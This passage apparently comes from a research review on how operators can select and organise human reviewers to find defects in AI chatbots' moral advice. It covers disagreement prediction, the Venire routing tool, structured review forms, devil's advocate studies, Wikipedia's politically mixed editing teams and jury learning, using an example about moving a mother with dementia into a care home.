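| Nothing | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Comments revealing demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Comments stating attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the new post | 71.4% | 62.6 |
| All comments | 65.9% | 55.9 |

Accuracy is misleading here because about 70% of the verdicts cleared the person who posted, so a model that cleared everybody would be right almost as often as the best model in the table. The F1 score averages performance on the two verdicts, so clearing everybody would score only about 41. The five similar comments brought a real improvement, but the predictions were still rough.

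The relevance of the comments mattered more than their number, since five random ones barely helped and the full history did not help. An operator recruiting reviewers could therefore ask each one to judge five cases about ageing parents before deciding whether she counts as an opponent of the care-home answer. General records of how she rates chatbots would probably be less useful.

Rough predictions can still improve a panel. If one reviewer in five would reject the answer, two reviewers drawn at random have a 36% chance of including at least one who would. If the operator can draw both from a shortlist on which half would reject it, the chance rises to 75%.

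### Which answers need more reviewers

An operator with a limited budget must decide which answers get extra reviewers and who those reviewers should be. These decisions are easy to confuse because he can base both on predicted disagreement. If he learns that reviewers would split evenly over an answer, he may want a larger panel, but he still doesn't know whom to put on it. Even if four people in five would accept the care-home answer, it still needs a reviewer who opposes it.

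Researchers predict disagreement in two main ways. In direct disagreement prediction, they train a model on items that several people have rated, and it learns to estimate from the item alone how much raters will disagree. The ratings don't have to identify who gave them. In rater-aware prediction, the model predicts each person's verdict separately, and the researchers count how many of the predicted verdicts conflict. This method requires a record of who gave each rating, but it can work with one rating per item. It can also list the people likely to disagree, which direct prediction can't.

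*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) says there is still relatively little work on predicting disagreement from text. Results so far suggest that finding contested items is easier than predicting what particular people will say about them. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably substitute for raters from different cultures, but that models trained for the task could identify items on which those raters disagreed.

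Even so, the predictions are imprecise. Sorensen and colleagues simulated 100 raters for each item and compared the predicted agreement with the real agreement. The predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in real agreement, though the real figures were noisy because each item had only about five raters.

Predicting that reviewers will disagree doesn't explain why they disagree either. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. If reviewers would split over the care-home answer because the son's message is unclear about how ill his mother is, the operator should ask him for more detail, since adding reviewers who oppose the move would not help.

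### Venire, a system for choosing which cases get a panel

The most fully tested routing system in this literature is *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a tool for Reddit's volunteer moderators. Moderators usually decide alone whether a comment breaks a rule, but in one earlier audit, pairs of reviewers disagreed on 23% of comments. *Venire* predicts how each moderator would vote on a comment and recommends some cases for a panel.

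Venire is rater-aware because its input includes a marker for a particular moderator, placed before the comment. BERT, an older language model, computes a numerical representation of the marker that takes the comment into account, and a final layer uses this to predict the moderator's decision. Training adjusts each marker to fit that moderator's past decisions. To assess a new comment, the system repeats the prediction for every moderator. Venire uses these predictions to decide whether to call in more people, whereas jury learning counts similar predictions as votes.

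Koshy and colleagues first tested the model on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people had rated each comment for toxicity on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a rating of three or more as "toxic". They trained the model on 75% of the comments and used 15% for the reported tests.

A real moderation log is smaller than this dataset and usually records one decision per comment. For the second test, the researchers therefore hired 34 online workers to apply a rule against rudeness and hostility from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The workers made one decision on each training comment and ten on each of the 200 test comments.

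| | Toxicity ratings | r/ChangeMyView rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments | About 80,700 | 3,280 |
| Decisions per training comment | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy in predicting one person's decision | 82% | 73% |
| Accuracy in predicting the majority's decision | 87% | 77% |
| Accuracy in predicting whether raters would split closely | 70% | 62% |
| Cases sent to a panel to nearly match a panel for every case | Just over 30% | About 60% |

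The figures for predicting close splits are less impressive than they look. In the first test, about 30% of comments split the raters three to two, so a model that never predicted a close split would also have been right about 70% of the time. In the second, the published precision and recall imply that about 39% of comments split the raters, so never predicting a split would have been right about 61% of the time. The online workers, who earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction, did no better than the model. The model can still rank comments to some extent. In the first test, it scored a closely split comment above one the raters agreed on 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

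Koshy and colleagues then simulated the whole process. For each comment, one randomly chosen rater made the initial decision. The system ranked the comments by a priority score and sent the highest-ranked ones to a panel, where a second rater voted and a third broke any tie. The researchers measured how often the final decision matched the majority of all the raters, and how often a panel produced a dissenting vote.

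They compared random selection with several priority scores, two of which matter most here. The majority-based score is |*h* − *M*|, the gap between the first rater's decision *h* (1 if positive, 0 if not) and the share *M* of raters predicted to make the positive decision. The disagreement score is the probability that two randomly chosen raters would be predicted to disagree, which is approximately 2*M*(1 − *M*).

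Suppose the operator applies both scores to AI answers, and the first reviewer approves each one (*h* = 1).

| Reviewers predicted to approve | Majority-based score | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The majority-based rule ranks the answer that only 20% would approve above the evenly split one, because the first reviewer is probably in the minority on it. The disagreement rule reverses that order. It also ranks the 20% and 80% cases equally, since it does not use the first reviewer's decision.

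In the toxicity simulation, the majority-based rule did best on both measures. Routing by the disagreement score found more dissent than random selection, but it did not seem to bring decisions closer to the majority.

Simple arithmetic helps explain this. If five raters split four to one, a single rater drawn at random sides with the majority 80% of the time. A panel of three of them always does, because it can contain at most one dissenter. If they split three to two, a panel raises the figure only from 60% to 70%. The disagreement score prioritizes these close splits, where a panel helps half as much and also overturns one in six initial decisions that already agreed with the majority. The majority-based score avoids much of this waste by prioritizing comments where the first rater was probably in the minority.

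Koshy and colleagues wanted moderators to apply a shared rule consistently, so they reasonably measured success by agreement with the majority. But the best rule in their simulation could work against an operator who is looking for defects in moral answers. Suppose 80% of reviewers would approve the care-home answer, which contains a false claim about dementia. If the first reviewer approves it too, the majority-based score is 0.2 and the answer goes to the back of the queue. If the first reviewer notices the claim and rejects the answer, the score is 0.8. Venire would then recommend a panel, which would probably outvote that reviewer unless its members read his reason.

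Moderators who tried the tool used its predictions in much the same way. Five of the six interviewed said they considered starting a panel when the model predicted that others would disagree with their decision, but only two said they would start one when it predicted that the team would be split. Four took a prediction that matched their decision as a reason not to start a panel. A reviewer who approves a popular but defective answer would get the same reassurance.

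### Choosing actual opponents

Venire predicts how each moderator will decide a case but doesn't use those predictions to choose panel members. Once a case goes to a panel, any moderator on the team can vote, and nobody sees the earlier votes before casting their own. Adversarial assignment would use the predictions to invite people likely to disagree with an answer, even if most of the pool would accept it.

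A team may also have no opponents to invite. Two of the moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed before building the tool thought members of the same team might agree with each other. One proposed using an outside panel from a "sister community". If nearly all of an operator's reviewers think the mother should move, the operator would also have to recruit elsewhere, perhaps through groups that campaign for old people's right to stay at home.

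Ranking reviewers by how likely they are to reject an output would sometimes pick the wrong person, because someone who rejects nearly everything would rank high. Evidence from chatbot safety ratings suggests this would happen often. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted those raters into two groups by value profile, the groups captured 60% of the useful information about individuals. The groups differed mainly in that one tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it, so the raters differed mostly in how strict they were. A four-group version cut almost evenly across age, gender and the other demographic categories.

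The operator can distinguish opposition from strictness by comparing how often a reviewer rejects answers on each side. Suppose Ruth rejects 60% of answers that favour moving a reluctant parent into a care home and 10% of those that favour leaving the parent at home, while George rejects 75% and 70%. A system that used only the first rate would choose George. Ruth is the better choice because her verdict depends on the conclusion. She also seems more likely to have thought about the case for staying at home.

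van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, come closer to matching people with items. Active learning saves money on training data by choosing which items people should label, and the researchers added a second step that chooses who labels each one. One of their rules picks the available annotator who has most often given whichever label is rarest so far. Another picks the person whose past items and labels are least like those of the other available annotators.

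They tested the rules by replaying existing ratings, including safety judgments on 990 chatbot conversations and labels for the moral content of tweets. On the conversations, they measured the gap between the trained model's predictions and the views of the worst-served 10% of annotators. Choosing annotators at random gave a gap of 0.453, and the rare-label rule gave 0.450, hardly an improvement. The least-similar rule reduced the gap to 0.370, but it also increased the model's error in predicting the overall spread of opinion from 0.100 to 0.142.

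For tweets about care, the same three methods gave 0.247, 0.249 and 0.243 for the worst-served annotators, so the choice of annotator made almost no difference. Each tweet had only about four ratings to choose from, compared with about 73 for each conversation. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their approach needs a large and varied pool. Adversarial assignment surely needs one too, since a pool of four people may not include a suitable opponent.

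Their system looks for annotators with unusual labels or histories so that a model can learn minority views. It doesn't identify the position an item takes, and the researchers didn't ask annotators to look for faults. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) presents a way to group raters by how they rate, which can reveal minority opinions inside larger groups. An operator might use it to find the older reviewers who favour care homes, whom a quota by age would miss. Neither system chooses reviewers for an AI moral answer because they are likely to reject it.

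An operator under pressure to release a model could use the predictions needed for adversarial assignment to choose reviewers who are likely to approve instead. Henderson and colleagues warn that people could use models of individual views to present a conflict in ways that avoid or provoke someone's opposition. An auditor could detect a friendly panel if the operator kept the predicted verdicts of every available reviewer, including those not chosen. But such a file would record many people's moral views. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people may not want their values exposed, and suggest letting them write their own profiles.

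### Keeping a random share

An operator who always follows the predictions will struggle to notice when they are wrong. Koshy and colleagues describe how this could happen with real moderation logs. Moderators choose which cases to handle, so a model trained on their decisions may poorly predict what they would do with the cases they avoid. Testing it on other decisions from the same log wouldn't reveal the problem, because the avoided cases are missing from the test too. The researchers would have to ask moderators to judge cases they had not chosen.

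Adversarial assignment would create the same gap. If the operator sends Ruth only answers that favour moving a parent, he stops learning how she judges the others. After a year her record is mostly rejections, and he can no longer tell whether she opposes these answers in particular or has become as strict as George.

He can prevent this by choosing some answers at random and assigning them to reviewers at random. If the answers weren't chosen at random, one that everyone is expected to like might never get a second reader. Among the random assignments where the model gave a 70% chance of rejection, about 70% of the reviewers should have rejected the answer if the model's probabilities are reliable. Sorensen and colleagues found that their model's probabilities were reliable in this sense on rating tasks, but the operator would have to check again for moral advice.

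Random assignment would also show whether opponents find more defects than supporters do. It needs a fair number of answers, because serious defects may be uncommon. If random reviewers find defects in 5 answers out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 50 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 7%. An operator who reviews 1,000 answers a month and assigns a tenth of them at random would need ten months to collect 1,000 randomly assigned answers.

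## What the opposing reviewer is asked to do

An operator who asks Ruth whether she approves of the care-home answer will learn little, because he chose her as someone likely to reject it. Suppose 5% of the answers that favour moving a reluctant parent are defective, and Ruth rejects 80% of the defective ones and 60% of the sound ones. Her rejection then raises the chance of a defect from 5% to just under 7%. Her rejection also gives the operator nothing to check or correct.

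Telling Ruth to ignore her own opinion probably wouldn't help much, since a similar instruction didn't prevent belief bias among Gampa and colleagues' participants. The operator can instead let her record her opinion in one place and ask her, in a separate place, to support any defect she claims.

### A form that separates the verdict from the defects

The table shows a possible review form, as Ruth might complete it for the care-home answer.

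| Part of the form | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| Facts that matter, listed before reading the answer | The mother refuses to leave, has fallen twice and has early dementia; her children take turns checking on her |
| Verdict on the conclusion | Moving her against her wishes would be wrong |
| Passage that contains a defect | "the dementia means she can no longer decide where to live" |
| Type of defect | False factual premise |
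| Reason | Many people with early dementia can still make this decision, and the son mentions no assessment |
| How to check it | Medical guidance on capacity to make decisions |
| What depends on it | The claim that the decision now falls to her children |
| Moral objections | Safety shouldn't come first if she understands the risk |

When Ruth claims a defect, she has to give a reason that someone on the other side could check. Tom, who thinks the mother should move, can look up the claim about dementia. If Ruth had written that a parent's freedom matters more than her safety, he could only have disagreed. That objection belongs in the last row, where the operator can count it if he wants to know how opinion is divided. Without that row, Ruth would be tempted to present her moral objection as a defect.

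Omissions are harder to record because the reviewer has no passage to quote. Suppose Ruth also complains that the answer never mentions a daily carer. She could quote the sentence about safety coming first, which the omission weakens, and explain that a carer might keep the mother safe at home.

A reviewer who finds no defect should have to list the claims she checked, because otherwise the quickest way to finish is to leave the form blank. Paying her for each objection instead would tempt her to invent some. Supporters should complete the same form so that the operator can compare what each side finds.

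### Grading moral reasoning apart from its conclusion

The form relies on people being able to judge moral reasoning without first agreeing on the verdict. Two research teams have tried this with AI answers to moral dilemmas.

*MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 dilemmas, each with its own marking scheme. In about 59% of them the AI system advises a person, and in the rest it must decide for itself what to do. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write the schemes. The schemes have at least 20 criteria each and 23,018 in total. Each criterion covers a single point that a marker can judge with a yes or no. The experts weighted the criteria from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert then reviewed each scheme and could add or change criteria.

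An answer earns points by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. For example, if three criteria are weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third earns six of the eight available points, or 75%. A language model marks the answers. Two human experts who marked the same responses applied the criteria fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

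The researchers also tested whether the schemes favour one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote strong, middling and weak arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and five others wrote strong arguments for the opposite one. Scores differed significantly between the three levels of quality, but the strong arguments on the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

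This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers assigned the first conclusion at random, so biased schemes would help the first group of experts on some dilemmas and the second group on others. The averages could match even if every scheme favoured one side. A better test would compare the two scores within each dilemma.

In the main results, the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers met, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logical process, such as justifying a trade-off between conflicting considerations. (The paper's text gives lower averages, but the scores it lists for each model support these.) Performance on mathematics and coding tests did not predict the scores. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which their developers have since replaced, so the method is now more useful than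 the rankings.

A marking scheme can help a reviewer notice omissions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure to consider the patients in a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance. The scheme is worse at catching false statements, because fewer than one criterion in ten describes something to avoid. The care-home answer could earn points for considering the mother's safety, her distress and the sister's role, and lose none for the false claim about dementia unless an expert had anticipated it. Ruth can report defects that the scheme doesn't list.

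Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) relied on human judges instead in *Discerning What Matters*, a study they presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The study divides moral competence into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help.

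In the first experiment, six language models and members of the public worked through 12 dilemmas from earlier research. Then 590 online raters compared pairs of responses and judged which was better on each of the five parts. No model did significantly worse than the public on any part. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, and its published score implies that raters would prefer its response to the public's about 58% of the time.

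For the second experiment, the team prepared 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. They also added responses from professional philosophers, and 586 raters compared the responses. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, which implies that raters would prefer its response about 41% of the time. Two models were also worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining the features or reaching a judgment.

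Kilov and colleagues argue that the older dilemmas were too easy because their writers had already selected the facts that mattered. But the models may also have seen those dilemmas during training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The models it tested are no longer current.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five parts, so an operator may not need to hire philosophers as reviewers. But the researchers hand-picked the best response from each human group, which probably made the public look more capable than it is. The raters were also members of the public, who might overlook strengths that a philosopher would notice, or prefer responses whose conclusions they shared.

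The son's message to the chatbot would probably resemble the second set of scenarios, with the falls and the diagnosis mixed in with family history and complaints about the stairs. This is why the form has Ruth list the important facts before she reads the answer. If she read the answer first, she might consider only the facts it mentions.

### Sincere opponents and devil's advocates

An operator with no opponents available could ask Tom, who thinks the mother should move, to argue that she should stay. Tom would then be a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a position.

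The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes her first experiment on the subject in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss compensation for a personal injury. All of them favoured a low amount, under $150,000. They didn't know that the experimenters had scripted every message they received. In the scripts, two group members agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or made the same argument as a devil's advocate.

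Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides in a balanced way, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting their own position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it matters what the devil's advocate really believes. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter again followed a script. Participants with a devil's advocate either didn't know her own view, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the three devil's advocates, whose results did not differ significantly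 from one another. Nemeth's magazine account doesn't include the size of the advantage.

In the third version, the dissenter believed what she was saying and everyone knew it, but the benefit disappeared because the experimenter had asked her to say it. So an operator should be careful about telling Ruth to argue against the care-home answer. He could instead ask her what she thinks is wrong with it.

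These experiments measure how other people respond to a dissenter. They can't show whether sincere opponents find better objections, because the sincere dissenters and the devil's advocates used the same script. Those responses matter more when reviewers discuss an answer than when an operator reads Ruth's form and looks up the medical guidance.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied how people look for information, which is closer to a reviewer's work. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others two members disagreed with the third. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was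 an important part of the explanation. If the result carries over to AI moral answers, reviewers who know that a colleague sincerely disagrees may be more willing to look up facts that could prove them wrong.

Other studies are more favourable to devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. A devil's advocate can be better than no dissent but worse than sincere dissent, so this is consistent with the result on information seeking. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two kinds of assigned dissent in 25 groups working on a planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues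 for a counterproposal. An operator who mainly wants to find false premises might therefore ask an assigned critic to point out faults without arguing for a counterproposal.

Sincere and assigned dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing option if their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

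A language model could play the part too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side four models consistently took on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and then had the models debate both sides. The models persuaded a judge more often when they argued for their original side, but a second judge rated their arguments for the other side higher in quality. Both judges were language models, so human reviewers might react differently. The result suggests that an assigned critic can produce good arguments without being very persuasive, and the quality of the arguments matters more to an operator who checks each claim separately.

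### Independent forms, then discussion, then adjudication

Reviewers should finish their forms before they learn what anyone else thinks. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) describes an experiment in which simply telling people what the rest of their group preferred led to worse decisions. In another study it cites, members of groups discussing students' grades nearly always stated their preferences early, and when members agreed, they often exchanged no information. If two friendly reviewers began by approving the care-home answer, Ruth might never mention the false claim.

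Collecting written forms is more reliable than asking people to keep their preferences to themselves, because nobody can reveal a preference too early. Klocke describes three experiments in which researchers told group members to share information before preferences. Members shared more information in all three, but decisions improved in only one of the two experiments that measured their quality.

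Discussion is useful afterwards because reviewers know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, in which no member of a group has enough information to identify the best option, but the group as a whole does. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave such a task to 135 groups of three, choosing among four job candidates. Groups that initially agreed on the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that initially disagreed did significantly better, even when no member had preferred the right candidate, and better still when one member had.

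The benefit came mainly from more intense discussion. In an earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), 12% of divided groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose members agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that this experiment did not reliably produce the disagreement it was meant to test.

Disagreement can also distort a discussion. In Klocke's experiment, divided groups made better decisions when they had received no special training, but their members also put more emphasis on information that supported their initial preferences. Groups also tend to talk about facts several members already know. Both tendencies could make reviewers overlook a defect that only one of them had found, so the operator should have them discuss every defect listed on the forms before they return to the verdict.

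Someone then has to rule on each claimed defect. One option is a mixed pair, with one person who accepts the answer's conclusion and one who rejects it. Neither should have reviewed the answer before. They read the quoted passage and the reason without learning which reviewer made the claim or what verdict she gave, and each decides separately whether the claim is correct. If both uphold it, the operator corrects the answer. If both dismiss it, he records a false alarm. If they disagree, he can consult a specialist or record the claim as contested.

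Both adjudicators should uphold Ruth's claim about dementia once they have read the medical guidance. They might disagree about the daily carer. The one who favours the move may think a carer's visits obviously wouldn't be enough after two falls, while the other may think any fair answer should mention them. The operator can't settle this by looking something up, but he could have the chatbot ask the son whether the family has considered a carer.

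The case for mixed pairs rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. Suppose opponents of the conclusion uphold 95% of real defects and 40% of groundless claims, supporters uphold 70% and 10% respectively, and adjudicators make mistakes independently.

| Pair | Real defects both uphold | Real defects both dismiss | Groundless claims both uphold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opponents | 90% | 0.3% | 16% |
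| Two supporters | 49% | 9% | 1% |
| One of each | 67% | 1.5% | 4% |

Under these assumptions, a mixed pair upholds a quarter as many groundless claims as two opponents do, and rarely dismisses a real defect. But the pair disagrees about roughly a third of real defects, and someone else has to examine those. Its advantage would shrink if both adjudicators relied on the same mistaken source.

### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

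Wikipedia is a large example of political opponents checking one another's work. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues examined more than 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. They then measured how widely each article's editors were spread between the two sides, and rated the article with software trained on Wikipedia's own quality grades.

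Articles with more politically divided editors were of higher quality, even after the researchers accounted for length and the number of edits and editors. In the 2017 version, a one-unit increase in the measure of division multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles, and by about two for articles on social issues and science.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase in the variance of editors' political positions, measured on a scale from −1 to +1. One unit would be the difference between a team that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the published figure uses the unadjusted variance, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12%. The measure of editors' political positions is also rough, with a correlation of only 0.35 with party identification among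 28 surveyed editors.

On the pages where editors discuss changes, the more divided teams debated more but were less abusive. They covered a narrower range of topics in more varied language, and they cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research.

The editors chose to take part, which limits what an operator can conclude. People willing to work with political opponents may be unusually patient or committed, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assigned mixed teams might not do better than uniform ones. They add that self-selection may be less extreme on Wikipedia than elsewhere because each topic has only one article, so anyone who wants to influence it has to deal with the other side. A paid reviewer of the care-home answer can submit her form without doing so.

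Wikipedia's rules probably contribute as well. An editor who objects to a sentence can point out that it lacks a source, and a political opponent can check this, much as Tom can check Ruth's claim about dementia. If an argument escalates, moderators can reverse changes, lock the article or ban people. In *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, James Evans, one of the researchers, told UChicago News that communities without such rules can become toxic, with shorter conversations and lower quality. The study didn't compare Wikipedia with a version without rules, so it can't show how much of the benefit depends on them.

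Editors who answered the researchers' survey said balance mattered too. Those who tried alone to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group had more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans. Ruth can find the false claim about dementia by herself, but if the reviewers will discuss the answer, the operator should invite at least one other person who shares her view.

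## Jury learning: choosing whose predicted verdicts count

A chatbot may advise thousands of people a day, but Ruth and Tom can review only a few of its answers. Jury learning is a cheaper substitute for a panel. A model uses people's ratings of earlier items to predict how each of them would rate a new one, so the jurors don't read the new item themselves. The operator chooses which kinds of people make up the jury.

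Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 and tested it on toxic online comments. Other researchers have since built stronger models of individual raters, but an operator who uses them still has to decide whose verdicts should count.

### From individual ratings to a jury's verdict

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on the toxicity dataset that Koshy and colleagues later used to test Venire. Each of the 17,280 raters scored at least 20 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They also gave their gender, race, education, politics and age, and said whether they were parents and whether religion was important to them. Jury learning has five steps.

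1. The model represents the comment's text, the individual rater and the rater's groups as three lists of numbers. BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, supplies the first list, and the model learns the other two from past ratings.
2. A network of the kind that film services use for recommendations combines the three lists and predicts the score that this rater would give.
3. The operator allots the seats, for example six to women and six to men. He can use any characteristic that the dataset records for every rater, or name particular people.
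4. The system draws 100 juries at random from the raters who fit those seats, and averages the predicted scores within each jury.
5. It returns the median of the 100 averages as the verdict, and shows the operator how the averages were spread.

The group information helps the model predict verdicts for raters who have scored few comments, because it can use scores from similar people. The individual information lets it learn how a rater differs from her groups. A film service usually has other viewers' ratings of a film, but nobody has rated the new comment, so the model has to rely on the comment's wording and the rater's scores for similar comments.

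A smaller example shows why the system takes a median. Five juries give a comment average scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.4, and the system flags any comment scoring above 1. The median is 0.9, so the comment passes. If the system used the mean, which is 1.18, the one outlying jury would have got the comment flagged. The operator can also see that two of the five juries would have flagged it, so he knows the decision was close. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the median offers less protection when the model misjudges most of the jurors in the same way.

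### Juries that change with the topic

The operator can change the jury from item to item. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six of the twelve seats stay fixed. The other six go to women if a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo, and to Black jurors if it contains #blm. In another, a news-sharing site reserves four seats for members of the group an article is about.

Moral advice would be harder to sort this way. The care-home answer is about old age, dementia and the strain on families who look after a parent. Six older people might well reach a different verdict from six people who care for a parent, so whoever labels the topic may also decide the outcome.

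### Counterfactual juries

If a jury approves a comment, the operator may want to know how different the jury would have to be to flag it. Gordon and colleagues use the term "counterfactual jury" for the jury closest to the original that would reverse the decision.

Suppose the operator gives eight jury seats to group A and four to group B. The model predicts an average score of 0.6 from people in group A and 1.5 from people in group B, and the system flags a comment when the jury's average is above 1.

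| Seats for A | Seats for B | Jury's average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.9 | Pass |
| 7 | 5 | (7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.975 | Pass |
| 6 | 6 | (6 × 0.6 + 6 × 1.5) / 12 = 1.05 | Flag |

Each seat that moves from group A to group B raises the average by 0.075, so it takes two moves to reverse the verdict. The counterfactual jury has six seats for each group.

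With many groups, the system has to search for the jury that minimises Σ(*p* − *q*)², where *p* is a group's present number of seats and *q* its new number. The seats must still add up to twelve, and the average must fall on the other side of the threshold. Moving two seats from A to B scores 2² + 2² = 8. If the jury also had members from a group C whose predicted score was the same as A's, taking one seat from A and one from C would score 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The search would choose the second option, although both move two seats, because squaring penalises a large loss for any one group.

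The calculation uses one average score for each group, ignoring differences within the group. If individual scores in each group had a standard deviation of 1, about 36% of juries with eight seats for A would average above 1 and flag the comment, compared with about 57% of juries with six seats for each group. Moving two seats reverses the official verdict, but the sampled juries are divided under both allocations.

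### How accurate the predicted jurors were

Researchers usually test a classifier against the majority's label, which can make it look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score on a common measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the researchers also counted the labels of people outside the majority. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

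They therefore tested jury learning on 24,545 individual ratings of 5,000 comments. They reported the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted score and the score the rater gave. If the model predicts 1.5 and the rater gives a 2, the error is 0.5.

| What the model used | MAE |
|---|---|
| The comment only (an ordinary classifier) | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
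| The comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

The full model's error also varied less across groups. It was 0.62 for Asian raters and 0.65 for Black raters, compared with 0.83 and 1.12 for the ordinary classifier.

Gordon and colleagues tested whole juries on 550 comments that ten people had rated. They averaged the model's predictions for those ten people and compared the result with the average of their actual ratings. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. They attribute the advantage to knowing who the ten raters were, since one unusual person can noticeably shift the average of a small group. The advantage would probably be smaller for a jury of several hundred.

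If the model's mistakes about different jurors were unrelated, averaging ten predictions should reduce an error of 0.61 to roughly 0.19, rather than 0.27. The comparison is rough because the 550 comments may not be typical, but it suggests that the model tends to misjudge several jurors in the same direction, which drawing more juries from the same model can't correct.

### What a demographic seat can tell the operator

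Group information reduced the error by 0.09, and information about individuals reduced it by another 0.20, so group information accounts for less than a third of the improvement. If an operator reserves a jury seat for a conservative woman, her verdict will depend much more on which conservative woman is chosen than on her belonging to that group.

Even that third may overstate how much demographics add. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon and colleagues never tested a model given the rater's identity but not her demographics. They ran that comparison themselves and found no real gain from demographics.

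Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why demographic groups can affect a jury's verdict even if they predict little about any one juror's. They divide each person's judgment of a comment into three parts: how people in general react to it, how the person's demographic profile shifts that reaction, and everything else about the person. Averaging the judgments of *n* people reduces the variance of the third part to 1/*n* of its original size but leaves the shift that members of a group share.

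Raters' labels differ only slightly by demographic group. Across three datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

Suppose the highest figure applies to two groups of equal size whose members' scores follow a bell curve. A random person from the stricter group would then give a higher score than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time. For juries of twelve drawn entirely from one group or the other, this rises to about 90%. Demographic seats can therefore shift the verdict if the operator fills most of the jury from one group. Moving two of the twelve seats from one group to the other would change the average score by only about 0.08 standard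 deviations, while random selection of jurors typically moves it by 0.28.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave language models the raters' demographic profiles. Predictions for individuals barely changed or became slightly worse, but predictions of how a whole pool would divide clearly improved. For the models they trained, the squared error of these pool predictions fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

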